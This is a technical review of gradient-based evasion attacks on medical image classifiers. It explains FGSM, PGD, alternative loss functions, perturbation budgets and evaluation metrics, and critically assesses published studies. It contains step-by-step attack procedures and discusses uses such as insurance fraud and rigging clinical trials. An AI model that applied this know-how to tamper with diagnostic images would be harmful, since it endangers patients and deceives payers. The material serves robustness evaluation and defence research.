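# Gradient-based evasion attacks on medical image classifiers: loss functions, target labels, optimisers and transfer between models

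## Medical image classifiers and what an attacker can do to them

An evasion attack makes a small, calculated change to an image so that a trained classifier gives the wrong answer. To a person, the altered image looks much like the original. Medical image classifiers are usually convolutional neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled scans to recognise, for example, pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Evasion differs from poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and from attacks that extract private details of the training data. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) sorts threats to clinical models in the same way.

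Szegedy and colleagues described the effect on ordinary images in 2013, and several groups, including Finlayson and colleagues, reproduced it on medical images in 2018. Many later attacks use gradients. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, calculates how it would change if each pixel were slightly brighter, and adjusts the pixels accordingly. How well this works depends on the loss, the label the attacker aims for, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into pixel changes), and the model the gradients come from. An attacker without access to the internals of the model under attack, called the victim model, may compute the changes on a surrogate model, to which the attacker has full access, and hope that they also work on the victim.

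### From pixels to probabilities

The network receives a greyscale scan as a grid of numbers. Its first convolutional layer slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds the products. The sums form a map with high values where the local pattern matches the filter, such as an edge at a certain angle. The network typically sets negative values to zero and passes the maps to the next layer, which combines them into maps of larger patterns. The process repeats through dozens of layers. The network then averages each final map into a single number and computes a weighted sum of these averages for each class. This sum is the class's logit, a raw score with no upper or lower limit.

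What happens to the logits next depends on whether the classes exclude one another. A skin lesion is a melanoma or a harmless mole, never both. For tasks like this the network applies the softmax function, which Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write as

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for melanoma, mole and keratosis become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always add up to one, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. If the lesion really is a melanoma, the margin (the true class's logit minus the largest other logit) is 2 − 1 = 1. The attack succeeds once the margin turns negative, which here would take no more than lowering the melanoma logit by 0.6 and raising the mole logit by 0.6.

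Chest X-rays need something else, because one film can show both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The network then puts each logit through its own sigmoid function, p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k)). The same logits of 2, 1 and 0 now give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and nothing forces them to add up to one. Each finding also has its own threshold, above which the system reports it. In 2023 Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, worked with networks of this sort that output 18 logits. There is no single margin in such a network: an attacker can push one finding below its threshold and leave the other seventeen alone, or add a finding to a healthy film. (With only two exclusive classes, softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, so a yes-or-no detector fits either description.)

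### What the attacker knows and wants

An attacker who has the victim model's weights can compute its gradients exactly. This is a direct attack, which most papers call white-box. An attacker who can only submit images and see the outputs has to find out by trial which changes help. An attacker with access to neither weights nor outputs has to compute the attack on a surrogate model and then use it on the victim, which is called a transfer attack. The term "black-box" usually covers both query and transfer attacks, and Ghamizi and colleagues add "grey-box" for an attacker who lacks the model but has the dataset used to build it.

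*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) gives the most careful account in the medical literature of what an attacker can do and know. Their attacker can alter the image on its way into the network, but cannot query the victim and never has its weights. Their experiments vary how much the attacker knows about the victim's architecture, training data and starting weights. They consider transfer the most realistic scenario for medical systems, but research long focused on direct attacks. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers from 2018 to 2021. All 16 tested direct attacks, and only five also tested anything weaker. The very high success rates of that period therefore mostly describe a worst case, which is sensible to measure when testing a model but reveals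 little about what an outsider could do.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, called the target class. The two are equivalent in two-class tasks, which nine of the 16 studies used, because there is only one wrong class. With more classes, the distinction matters clinically. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that confusing two diseases with similar treatments does less harm than confusing two with different treatments, so attacks that cause the same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm.

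### How large a change may be

Attacks are studied under a limit on how much the image can change, since anyone can fool a classifier by blacking out the film. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε, on the change to any single pixel: ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. Ma and colleagues attribute the popularity of this L∞ norm to its fit with human perception. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, so it limits the total change but allows large changes to individual pixels.

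The two norms permit quite different images. In a scan of 224 by 224 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a total L2 change of 0.01 × √50,176 = 2.24. With the same L2 budget, an attacker could instead turn five black pixels white, since √5 is about 2.24, and leave the rest of the scan untouched.

A value of ε can't be interpreted without the pixel scale. Bortsova and colleagues used ε = 0.02 for most of their experiments, on intensities rescaled to run from −1 to 1. That budget is 1% of the range, or about 2.6 grey levels in an 8-bit image. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that a COVID-19 classifier fails at ε = 0.021, defined as 2.1% of the full range. That is about 5.4 grey levels, about twice the budget of Bortsova and colleagues, although the two values of ε are nearly equal. The review *Explainability and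 Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites accuracies of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI at ε = 0.004, but doesn't give the scale, so the budget could be one grey level or half of one.

Even a properly stated ε does not settle how visible a change is. Some researchers therefore measure or restrict the structural similarity index, SSIM, which compares the two images patch by patch:

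SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)]

Here μ and μ′ are the mean brightness of the original and the altered patch, σ² and σ′² are their variances, s is the covariance between them, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. An attacker under an SSIM limit must keep the average score over all patches above a set minimum. When Bortsova and colleagues compared images at ε = 0.02, the change was visible but subtle on chest X-rays, and almost imperceptible on retinal photographs and tissue slides. Within the same ε, an attack that changed the pixels in one step gave a lower SSIM than one that took many small steps. The first authors judged visibility by eye on a subset of images, and did not test it with radiologists.

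The harm a perturbation does depends on its pattern as well as its size. The same group randomly shuffled each computed perturbation across the image, which keeps every pixel change but destroys the pattern. At ε = 0.02, the shuffled noise left the performance of the tissue and X-ray classifiers unchanged to two decimal places and barely changed that of the retinal classifier, while the unshuffled perturbations greatly reduced the performance of all three. This result counts against the claim in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* that clinical systems may already be in danger in routine use because JPEG compression and scanner calibration produce changes of comparable magnitude. The experiment does not rule out that danger, because compression artefacts have more structure than shuffled noise, but comparable magnitude is not evidence for it.

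### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly. It depends on the decision threshold and on the mix of cases. For example, if 95% of the images come from healthy patients, a model that labels every image "healthy" is 95% accurate.

The AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that healthy images tend to score above diseased ones. Random damage would not cause this, since a model left with no information has an AUC near 0.5. An attacker who knows the true labels can cause it by lowering the scores of diseased images and raising those of healthy ones. AuntMinnie's *Is artificial intelligence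 vulnerable to cyberattacks?* reports that in 2018 experiments by Finlayson and colleagues, a direct attack reduced a chest X-ray model's AUC from 0.937 to 0.000 and its accuracy from 94.9% to zero. The model's average confidence rose from 96.1% to 100%, so high confidence did not indicate that an image was sound.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the victim model misclassifies. Ghamizi and colleagues give the traditional definition as 1 minus the accuracy on attacked images, which includes errors the model already made on the clean images. Suppose a model classifies 750 of 1,000 clean images correctly. The formula gives a success rate of 25% before any attack. If an attack then makes the model misclassify 300 of those 750 images, and the 250 earlier errors stay wrong, the formula gives 550 / 1,000 = 55%, although the attack succeeded on only 300 / 750 = 40% of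 the images the model had classified correctly. In general, if a is the clean accuracy and r the accuracy under attack, the rate that excludes earlier errors is (a − r) / a, provided the attack never turns an error into a correct answer.

Excluding images the model misclassified before the attack barely changes the success rate for a strong model. In the Finlayson experiments, a transfer attack cut accuracy from 94.9% to 15.1%, which is a success rate of 84.9% by the traditional formula and 84.1% with the earlier errors excluded. Many medical benchmarks produce weak models, and for these the earlier errors can account for most of the reported success rate.

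Films with several findings pose a further difficulty because a prediction can be partly right. Ghamizi and colleagues propose k-accuracy, the overlap between the k most probable predicted findings and the top k true ones, divided by k. The choice of k changed which model looked most robust. Under the same direct attack on films from the ChestX-Ray14 collection, a network trained on that collection kept 13.78% accuracy at k = 1, while one trained on another set, PadChest, kept 8.25%. At k = 3 the order reversed, with 21.41% for the ChestX-Ray14 network and 34.94% for the PadChest network.

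### The image collections

Most of the experiments draw on a handful of public datasets:

- ChestX-Ray14 holds 112,120 frontal chest X-rays with labels for 14 findings that can occur together.
- CheXpert holds about 224,000 chest radiographs and marks each finding as positive, negative or uncertain.
- The Kaggle retinopathy set holds 88,702 colour photographs of the retina, which human graders labelled for the severity of diabetic eye disease.
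- PatchCamelyon holds 327,680 small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, each with a yes-or-no label for metastatic cancer at its centre.
- MedMNIST is a family of small, standardised biomedical image sets, originally 28 pixels across, that cover many kinds of scan.

Software, not radiologists, assigned the labels in ChestX-Ray14 and CheXpert, so the "true" class in an experiment is itself sometimes wrong.

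### Motives and incidents

Authors most often propose money as the motive. Bortsova and colleagues describe providers who already manipulate diagnostic codes to get higher reimbursements, and suggest that altering an image so that the software returns the lucrative diagnosis would be harder to detect than a false code. They cite an estimate that fraud and error together consume 6.19% of world health spending, which shows how much money is at stake in deceiving payers but not that doing so requires an evasion attack. A drug company could likewise perturb the scans in a clinical trial so that an automated reader finds the desired effect. Ma and colleagues add sabotage, in which someone causes misdiagnoses to disrupt care.

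These motives call for different attacks. A saboteur may accept any error, while someone committing billing fraud or rigging a trial needs a particular one. The fraudulent provider is already inside the system and probably knows the right diagnosis, but has no obvious access to the weights of a vendor's model. Transfer attacks are designed for this situation.

Bortsova and colleagues thought evasion with invisible perturbations more likely than outright forgery, because realistic fake scans were hard to make in 2020. That argument has weakened. In a study covered by The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* in March 2026, only 41% of radiologists spontaneously identified AI-generated images when they did not know the purpose of the test. Evasion has the advantage of keeping the patient's real anatomy in the image, but this also means that a radiologist who reads the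 image can still reach the right diagnosis. This matters in England, where *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, a government announcement of June 2026, describes chest X-ray software as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists. According to the announcement, the software is in use at half of the NHS trusts and due at all of them by 2029.

Searches up to October 2026 found no confirmed case of an evasion attack on a deployed clinical system. Specialists still describe the threat as hypothetical. For example, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) says that an attack "could theoretically" suppress a detection or create false alerts. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, an account of a session at a 2026 radiology congress, opens with a 2021 hospital attack in Ireland, but that attack used ordinary ransomware.

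AI Security Wire's web page *Incident Report* claims that an unnamed NHS trust confirmed a real attack in May 2026, in which someone had perturbed between 340 and 400 chest X-rays over six weeks. The page names neither the vendor nor an author, and no supporting statement from the NHS, the regulators or the press could be found. The account also seems inconsistent. The perturbation supposedly produced high-confidence negative results, which would cluster scores near zero, but the vendor supposedly noticed the attack because scores had drifted to the middle of the range.

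## How a gradient changes a diagnosis

Attacking a network uses the same calculation as training one. In training, software passes a labelled image through the network and computes a loss. It then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to find how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, continues the backward pass to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

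The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for one image is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true class y. For the melanoma in the earlier example, with a probability of 0.67, the loss is 0.41. At a probability of 0.10 it would be 2.30. The gradient for pixel i is

g_i = ∂ℓ/∂x_i = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) · ∂z_k/∂x_i

where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The factors in brackets are −0.33 for melanoma, 0.24 for mole and 0.09 for keratosis. Raising the loss therefore means lowering the melanoma logit and raising the other two, the mole logit most. The same formula holds for a chest X-ray network with a separate sigmoid for each finding, provided the loss adds up the cross-entropies of all findings. An attacker who follows that loss pushes every finding the wrong way at once.

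### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For a small change δ to the image, a first-order expansion approximates the new loss as

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

Because the L∞ budget applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can maximise each term on its own, by setting δ_i to ε where the gradient is positive and to −ε where it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in a 2015 paper:

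x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε · Σ_i |g_i|, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradients. A pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient, because the budget limits each pixel separately. An L2 budget is shared across all pixels, so the best change would be proportional to the gradient. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass. The attacker then clips any pixel outside the valid brightness range.

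### Why invisible changes add up

A linear classifier shows why the attack is strong. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products to get a score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is 0.001 or −0.001, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and ε is 1/255, or one grey level.

Changing a single input by one grey level moves the score by about 0.000004. If the attacker changes every input by one grey level in the direction that lowers the score, the effects add up to 150,528 × 0.001 / 255 = 0.59. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is √150,528 × 0.001 / 255 = 0.0015. This is smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388, although every input has changed by the same amount. Shuffling a perturbation has much the same effect as choosing random signs, which is why the shuffled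 noise in the experiments of Bortsova and colleagues had so little effect.

Whether lowering the score by 0.59 changes the diagnosis depends on how confident the classifier was. If the score is the disease logit minus the healthy logit, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% probability of disease. The attack lowers it to −0.09, or 48%, which changes the diagnosis to healthy. If the score were 3, or 95%, the attack would need a budget of about five grey levels to change the diagnosis. With weights five times as large, about one grey level would be enough.

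### Many steps: projected gradient descent

A real network is only approximately linear, and only close to the original image. As the pixels move, units in the network switch on or off and the gradient changes, so a direction that raised the loss at first may later lower it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
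2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Keep only the sign of the gradient for each pixel.
4. Move every pixel by a small step α in that direction.
5. Clip each pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget, and keep it within the valid brightness range.
6. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

As a formula, this is

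xᵗ = Π_ε( xᵗ⁻¹ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(xᵗ⁻¹, y)) )

where Π_ε stands for the clipping. Take a pixel with an original value of 120, a budget of 4 grey levels and a step of 1. If its gradient stays positive, the pixel climbs to 124 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 125, and clipping returns it to 124. If changes elsewhere in the image then reverse the sign of its gradient, it moves back to 123. FGSM has no way to make such a correction. The basic iterative method, BIM, uses the same steps but always starts from the original image.

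Taking more steps makes an attack more likely to succeed, up to a point. Kovalev and Voynov (2019), in *Influence of Control Parameters and the Size of Biomedical Image Datasets*, ran a variant of PGD on eight X-ray and microscopy tasks. The success rate, measured only on images the network had classified correctly, rose with the number of steps and appeared to have levelled off in six of the eight tasks. The attacks succeeded much less often on images the network had classified with more than 95% confidence. This may be partly due to the variant, which followed the gradient of the predicted class's probability. That gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1, and because the variant didn't take the gradient's sign, a small gradient meant a small step.

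Testing with a single-step attack can also make a network look much safer than it is. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested classifiers that sort blood cells into malaria-infected and uninfected. One was Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They had compressed it to fit on a portable device by rounding much of its arithmetic to 8-bit integers. Under FGSM, the compressed network kept 68% accuracy and the uncompressed one 15%, so compression appeared to protect it. Twenty steps of PGD at ε = 0.03, about 7.7 grey levels, then reduced the compressed network's accuracy to 0%. Two other small networks, ViT-Tiny and the convolutional MobileNetV3, also fell to 0%. With two classes, guessing would give about 50%, while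 0% means that every infected cell was labelled uninfected and every uninfected cell infected.

Hasan and colleagues blame the misleading FGSM result on gradient masking, in which small irregularities in the loss make the gradient a poor guide. But their algorithm takes all its gradients from the uncompressed network, where FGSM worked well. The single step may have left many images so close to the decision boundary that the rounding moved them back across it.

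### What Ma and colleagues found

A study by Ma and colleagues, posted in 2019 and published in a journal in 2021, is the main source of the claim that medical images are easier to attack than ordinary photographs. They started with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They retrained it on three two-class tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs (75,397 training images), distinguishing collapsed lung from no finding in chest X-rays (53,219), and distinguishing malignant from benign skin lesions (18,438).

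All the attacks were direct and untargeted. PGD took 20 steps of ε/10 and BIM took 40 steps of ε/40. The fourth attack, CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, took the same steps as PGD but followed a loss based on the margin instead of the cross-entropy. At ε = 1/255, the networks had these accuracies:

| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03% | 93.99% | 87.62% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 1.90% | 29.98% |
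| BIM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| CW | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.21% |

The figures for attacked skin images appear to exclude images the network had already misclassified. It classified 467 of the 533 clean test images correctly, and 29.98% matches 140 out of 467. Nearly a third of those 467 images were still classified correctly after one attack step, but almost none were after twenty, so the loss was far from linear even within this tiny perturbation budget.

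On the chest X-rays, PGD needed an even smaller perturbation. At ε = 0.3/255, it reduced accuracy to 0.56%, while FGSM reduced it to 16.26%. Ma and colleagues say that attacks on natural images often need a perturbation above 8/255 to be generally successful.

The networks received pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, but the paper doesn't specify whether ε refers to that scale or to one from 0 to 1. A budget of 1/255 is therefore either half a grey level or a whole one, and 0.3/255 is at most 0.3 of a level. An 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels, so rounding would erase a change that small. To keep the change, an attacker would have to alter the image after the software had loaded it, or use a format with finer steps, such as the 16-bit files in which some hospitals store X-rays.

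The chest X-ray network was also weaker than its 94% accuracy suggests, with an AUC of only 0.61 on clean images. Films without findings probably far outnumbered those with a collapsed lung, which would have inflated the accuracy. The attack did make the network perform much worse, but it had little diagnostic skill to begin with. The retinal network had a clean AUC of 0.82, so it is better evidence of how much an attack can degrade diagnosis.

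### Two explanations: texture and oversized networks

One of two reasons Ma and colleagues give for the vulnerability is that medical images have complex textures. They compared saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the largest gradients, for medical images and photographs. In some medical images, the highlighted areas were much larger and included tissue with no clear relevance to the diagnosis. This is consistent with how FGSM works, because large gradients over a wide area increase the sum of absolute gradients that the attack exploits. But the evidence consists of a few example images. Ma and colleagues don't report that sum for whole datasets, which would have tested the idea directly, and they concede that photographs can also have complex textures.

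Their preferred explanation is that networks designed for 1,000 classes of photographs are too large for simple medical tasks. As evidence, they show that medical images produced much simpler patterns than photographs at an intermediate layer of the network. They also plotted how the loss changed as they moved individual images up to 8/255 along the network's own gradient and along a gradient from separately trained networks. The loss rose steeply around medical images and stayed almost flat around photographs. The steep rise confirms that the medical networks are easy to attack, but doesn't show whether their size is the cause. Testing that would require training smaller networks on the same images, which the study didn't do.

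In 2022, *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* compared medical networks of different complexity and found that, with standard training, the simpler ones withstood attacks better. It recommends that developers choose the simplest of the networks that perform equally well on clean images.

A developer can't count on a compact network to be robust, though. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four networks with fewer than a million parameters each, and all four deteriorated badly under FGSM and PGD. This result is still consistent with the size explanation, because they used only 50 training images per class, and even a small network is large relative to so little data.

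### Are medical images really easier to attack?

Ma and colleagues took their figure of 8/255 from a 2017 paper by Kurakin and colleagues, not from their own attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The attacks in the 2017 paper were targeted. Forcing a 1,000-class network to choose one particular wrong answer is harder than forcing a two-class network to choose its only wrong answer, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

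Changes much smaller than 8/255 can affect natural-image networks. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) used a budget of one grey level for direct attacks on such networks, with FGSM and with eight steps of PGD. Among networks pretrained on a medium-sized image collection, ResNets withstood FGSM better than transformers did, but PGD less well. If a budget of one grey level is enough to show differences in robustness, 8/255 is a poor estimate of the budget at which these networks begin to fail.

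**Number of classes.** The vulnerability of medical networks doesn't seem to come from having only two classes. Ma and colleagues repeated their chest X-ray attacks with three and four classes. At ε = 0.3/255, accuracy under FGSM fell from 16.26% with two classes to 10.07% with three and 3.01% with four. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94% to 84%, but attacks still succeeded more often with more classes when images the network had already misclassified were excluded. The added classes, masses and nodules, may be harder to tell apart, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, also found vulnerability in all three types of task they tested: a two-class melanoma network, a multi-class retinopathy network, and a multi-finding network for ChestX-Ray14.

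*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) makes the most careful comparison, using seven radiology datasets and four natural ones. Each task was a choice between two equally common classes. All images measured 224 by 224 pixels, and each training set held between 500 and 1,750 images. Konz and Mazurowski trained six convolutional networks on each dataset and measured how much FGSM raised the loss at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The loss typically rose more for the radiology networks. The difference between medical and natural images therefore remains when the number of classes, image size and training set size are the same.

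Images with the same number of pixels don't always contain the same amount of detail. Three of the four natural collections, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST, consist of images about 30 pixels across, which Konz and Mazurowski had to enlarge, while X-rays start out much larger than 224 pixels. The linear classifier shows why this could matter. If someone enlarges an image by copying each pixel into a block of four and divides each weight by four, the score, the sum of the absolute weights and the effect of the attack all stay the same. Extra pixels help the attacker only if the network uses extra detail in them, and enlarging an image adds no detail.

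There is little sign that training-set size explains the vulnerability. Kovalev and Voynov gradually enlarged a training set of breast tissue images, retraining and attacking the network each time. The results did not confirm their expectation that the attack's success rate would depend on the size of the set. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the skin network had by far the fewest training images, yet it withstood FGSM best.

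Konz and Mazurowski's comparison does not control for performance on clean images. With 1,000 training images, their ResNet-18 had a clean test loss of 0.53 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 1.35 on CheXpert X-rays. A network that does worse on clean images tends to have smaller margins, so a smaller perturbation can change its answers. Measuring the attack's effect by the rise in cross-entropy adds to the problem. If an attack lowers the true class's score by 0.59, the cross-entropy rises by only 0.005 for an image that started with a score of 5, but by 0.46 for a misclassified image that started at −1. The same attack would therefore appear more damaging on the harder task. Konz and Mazurowski also plotted the drop in accuracy, which avoids this distortion but not the effect of smaller margins.

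Konz and Mazurowski explain the difference by what they call label sharpness, which measures how alike two images can be and still have different labels:

K = max over pairs of |y_j − y_k| / ‖x_j − x_k‖

With labels of 0 and 1, the sharpness K is one divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. A small tumour changes the label of a breast scan but few of its pixels, whereas images of a cat and a lorry differ almost everywhere. K was about 2.5 times as high for the radiology datasets as for the natural ones. In their theory, the smallest change that can flip an answer is at least M / (√2 K), where M is the difference between the network's outputs for the true class and its closest rival. A higher K therefore lowers this bound.

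The data support this explanation only in part. At ε = 2/255, the correlation between label sharpness and the rise in loss across all eleven datasets was between 0.37 and 0.70, depending on the network. Within the radiology datasets alone, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.71. Within the natural datasets, it was negative for all six networks, between −0.36 and −0.42, so sharper labels went with smaller rises in loss. With only four natural datasets, this could be chance. Still, much of the overall correlation seems to arise because the radiology datasets have sharper labels and are also easier to attack than the natural ones. Any other difference between the two groups could equally explain why the radiology datasets are easier to attack.

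"Medical images" may also be too broad a category. When Konz and Mazurowski added a set of skin photographs, some networks trained on it fell between the radiology and natural groups, while others came close to the natural group. The skin network was also the most resistant to FGSM in the study by Ma and colleagues, and Kovalev and Voynov found that success rates rose less on tissue slides than on X-rays as the budget grew. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a single gradient step does more damage to networks trained on radiology images than to comparable networks trained on photographs. An experiment would have to match the two groups on clean accuracy and original detail, and attack both with PGD, to show that the images themselves are responsible.

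### Direct attacks on newer networks

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that direct attacks still defeat medical networks without a specific defence, including network types that were rare in medicine when the early studies appeared. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero trained four compact networks, including vision transformers and ABMIL, which scores many small regions of an image and combines them. They attacked the networks on seven MedMNIST datasets with FGSM and ten-step PGD, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. ZACH-ViT, the transformer the study is about, kept on average 23% of its clean score under FGSM and 18% under PGD. ABMIL kept 31% and 30%, though it started from a lower clean score on most of the datasets.

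The same study also shows that testing a classifier on ordinary image damage can't replace a gradient-based test. Under noise, blur, JPEG compression, changes in brightness and contrast, and blocked-out patches, ZACH-ViT kept 92% of its score and ABMIL 96%. ZACH-ViT ranked first of the four networks against this kind of damage but second to ABMIL under PGD.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, are vulnerable too. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) tested them on several types of medical scan. Models with standard medical fine-tuning did well on clean images, but PGD on the images reduced their overall accuracy to about 25–26%. Like the malaria study, these experiments used only medical images, so they don't show whether the models would be less vulnerable on photographs.

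An attack can also use a gradient to change an image indirectly, without editing its pixels. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images guided by text. The attack leaves both the generator and the classifier unchanged and adjusts the numerical representation of the text until the generated X-ray misleads the classifier. The paper argues that most robustness tests still rely on per-pixel budgets, which may not capture realistic variation between X-rays.

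## The loss function the attack follows

PGD increases whatever loss the attacker chooses. Most attacks use the cross-entropy because the training code already computes it. Other losses measure more directly how close the network is to a wrong answer, and their different gradients may change the pixels differently. The attacker chooses the label used in the loss separately. Here it is the true class y, unless the attack is targeted.

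### Five losses and their gradients

In the table, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, z is a logit, p is a softmax probability, and r is the wrong class with the largest logit. For the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three largest logits in descending order. The DLR gradient shown applies while the network still classifies the image correctly.

| Loss | What the attacker raises | Gradient |
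|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | Σ_{j≠y} p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y) |
| Class probability | −p_y | p_y Σ_{j≠y} p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y) |
| Raw logit | −z_y | −∇z_y |
| Margin | z_r − z_y | ∇z_r − ∇z_y |
| DLR | −(z_y − z_r) / (z₁ − z₃) | [(z₁ − z₃)∇z₂ − (z₂ − z₃)∇z₁ − (z₁ − z₂)∇z₃] / (z₁ − z₃)² |

The first row follows from the gradient used for FGSM, Σ_k (p_k − y_k)∇z_k. The probabilities add up to one, so the true class's factor, p_y − 1, is minus the sum of the other probabilities. Each wrong class therefore contributes the direction that raises its logit relative to the true class's logit, weighted by the wrong class's probability.

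The class-probability gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y. Because p_y is positive, the signs don't change, so in exact arithmetic FGSM and PGD take the same steps with either loss. The steps differ in attacks that use the size of the gradient, such as the variant Kovalev and Voynov ran. The weights in the class-probability gradient add up to p_y(1 − p_y), which is at most 0.25 and shrinks towards zero when the network is sure of either the true class or a wrong one.

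Lowering the true class's raw logit doesn't always bring a misclassification closer. Suppose brightening a pixel lowers the melanoma logit by 0.5 and the mole logit by 0.7. An attacker following the melanoma logit alone would brighten the pixel, although this widens melanoma's lead by 0.2. The margin loss avoids this mistake because it uses the difference between the two logits. Carlini and Wagner introduced it in 2017 as a quantity to minimise, max(z_y − z_r, −κ). The constant κ sets how far past the decision boundary the attack should go. With κ = 0, the gradient becomes zero as soon as the network misclassifies the image, and the attack stops.

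Croce and Hein introduced the DLR in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so adding a constant to every logit or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change it. Neither operation changes the network's diagnosis either. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a DLR of −0.5, and so do logits of 40, 20 and 0. The cross-entropy for the same two sets is 0.41 and about 0.000000002. Multiplying the logits by 20 can therefore make a network look much harder to attack with cross-entropy.

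### When confidence shrinks the gradient

For a melanoma with logits of 12, 2 and 1, the probabilities of the two wrong classes are 0.000045 and 0.000017. The weights in the cross-entropy gradient add up to about 0.00006, compared with 0.33 for the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0. The margin gradient has a weight of 1 in both cases.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so shrinkage alone does not weaken them. Shrinkage matters if the attacker takes plain gradient steps or adds a second term to the loss, such as a penalty on visible changes, which can then outweigh the first. It can also matter with optimisers such as Adam, which correct for the gradient's scale only up to a point.

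On a chest X-ray network with a separate sigmoid for each finding, gradient shrinkage changes even the signed steps, because the attacker sums the losses of several findings. Suppose a film shows two findings, one that the network detects with a logit of 4 and one that it misses with a logit of −2. Their weights in the summed cross-entropy gradient are 0.018 and 0.88, so the attack puts 49 times as much weight on the finding that the network already gets wrong. Summing the margins instead would weight both findings equally, and the attacker could drop each one once its prediction had flipped.

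### Higher cross-entropy does not always mean an error

With three or more classes, an attack can raise the cross-entropy substantially without changing the predicted class. Suppose one perturbation of a melanoma image gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for melanoma, mole and keratosis, and another gives 0.48, 0.51 and 0.01. An attacker choosing by cross-entropy would pick the first, which scores 0.92 against 0.73, but the network still predicts melanoma for it, while the second changes the prediction to mole.

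A network with K classes can be right at any cross-entropy up to log K, and wrong at any value above log 2, or 0.69. The range where both outcomes are possible runs from 0.69 to 1.61 for the five grades of diabetic eye disease, and from 0.69 to 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With two classes there is no overlap, and a cross-entropy above 0.69 always means an error. The margin has no such overlap for any number of classes.

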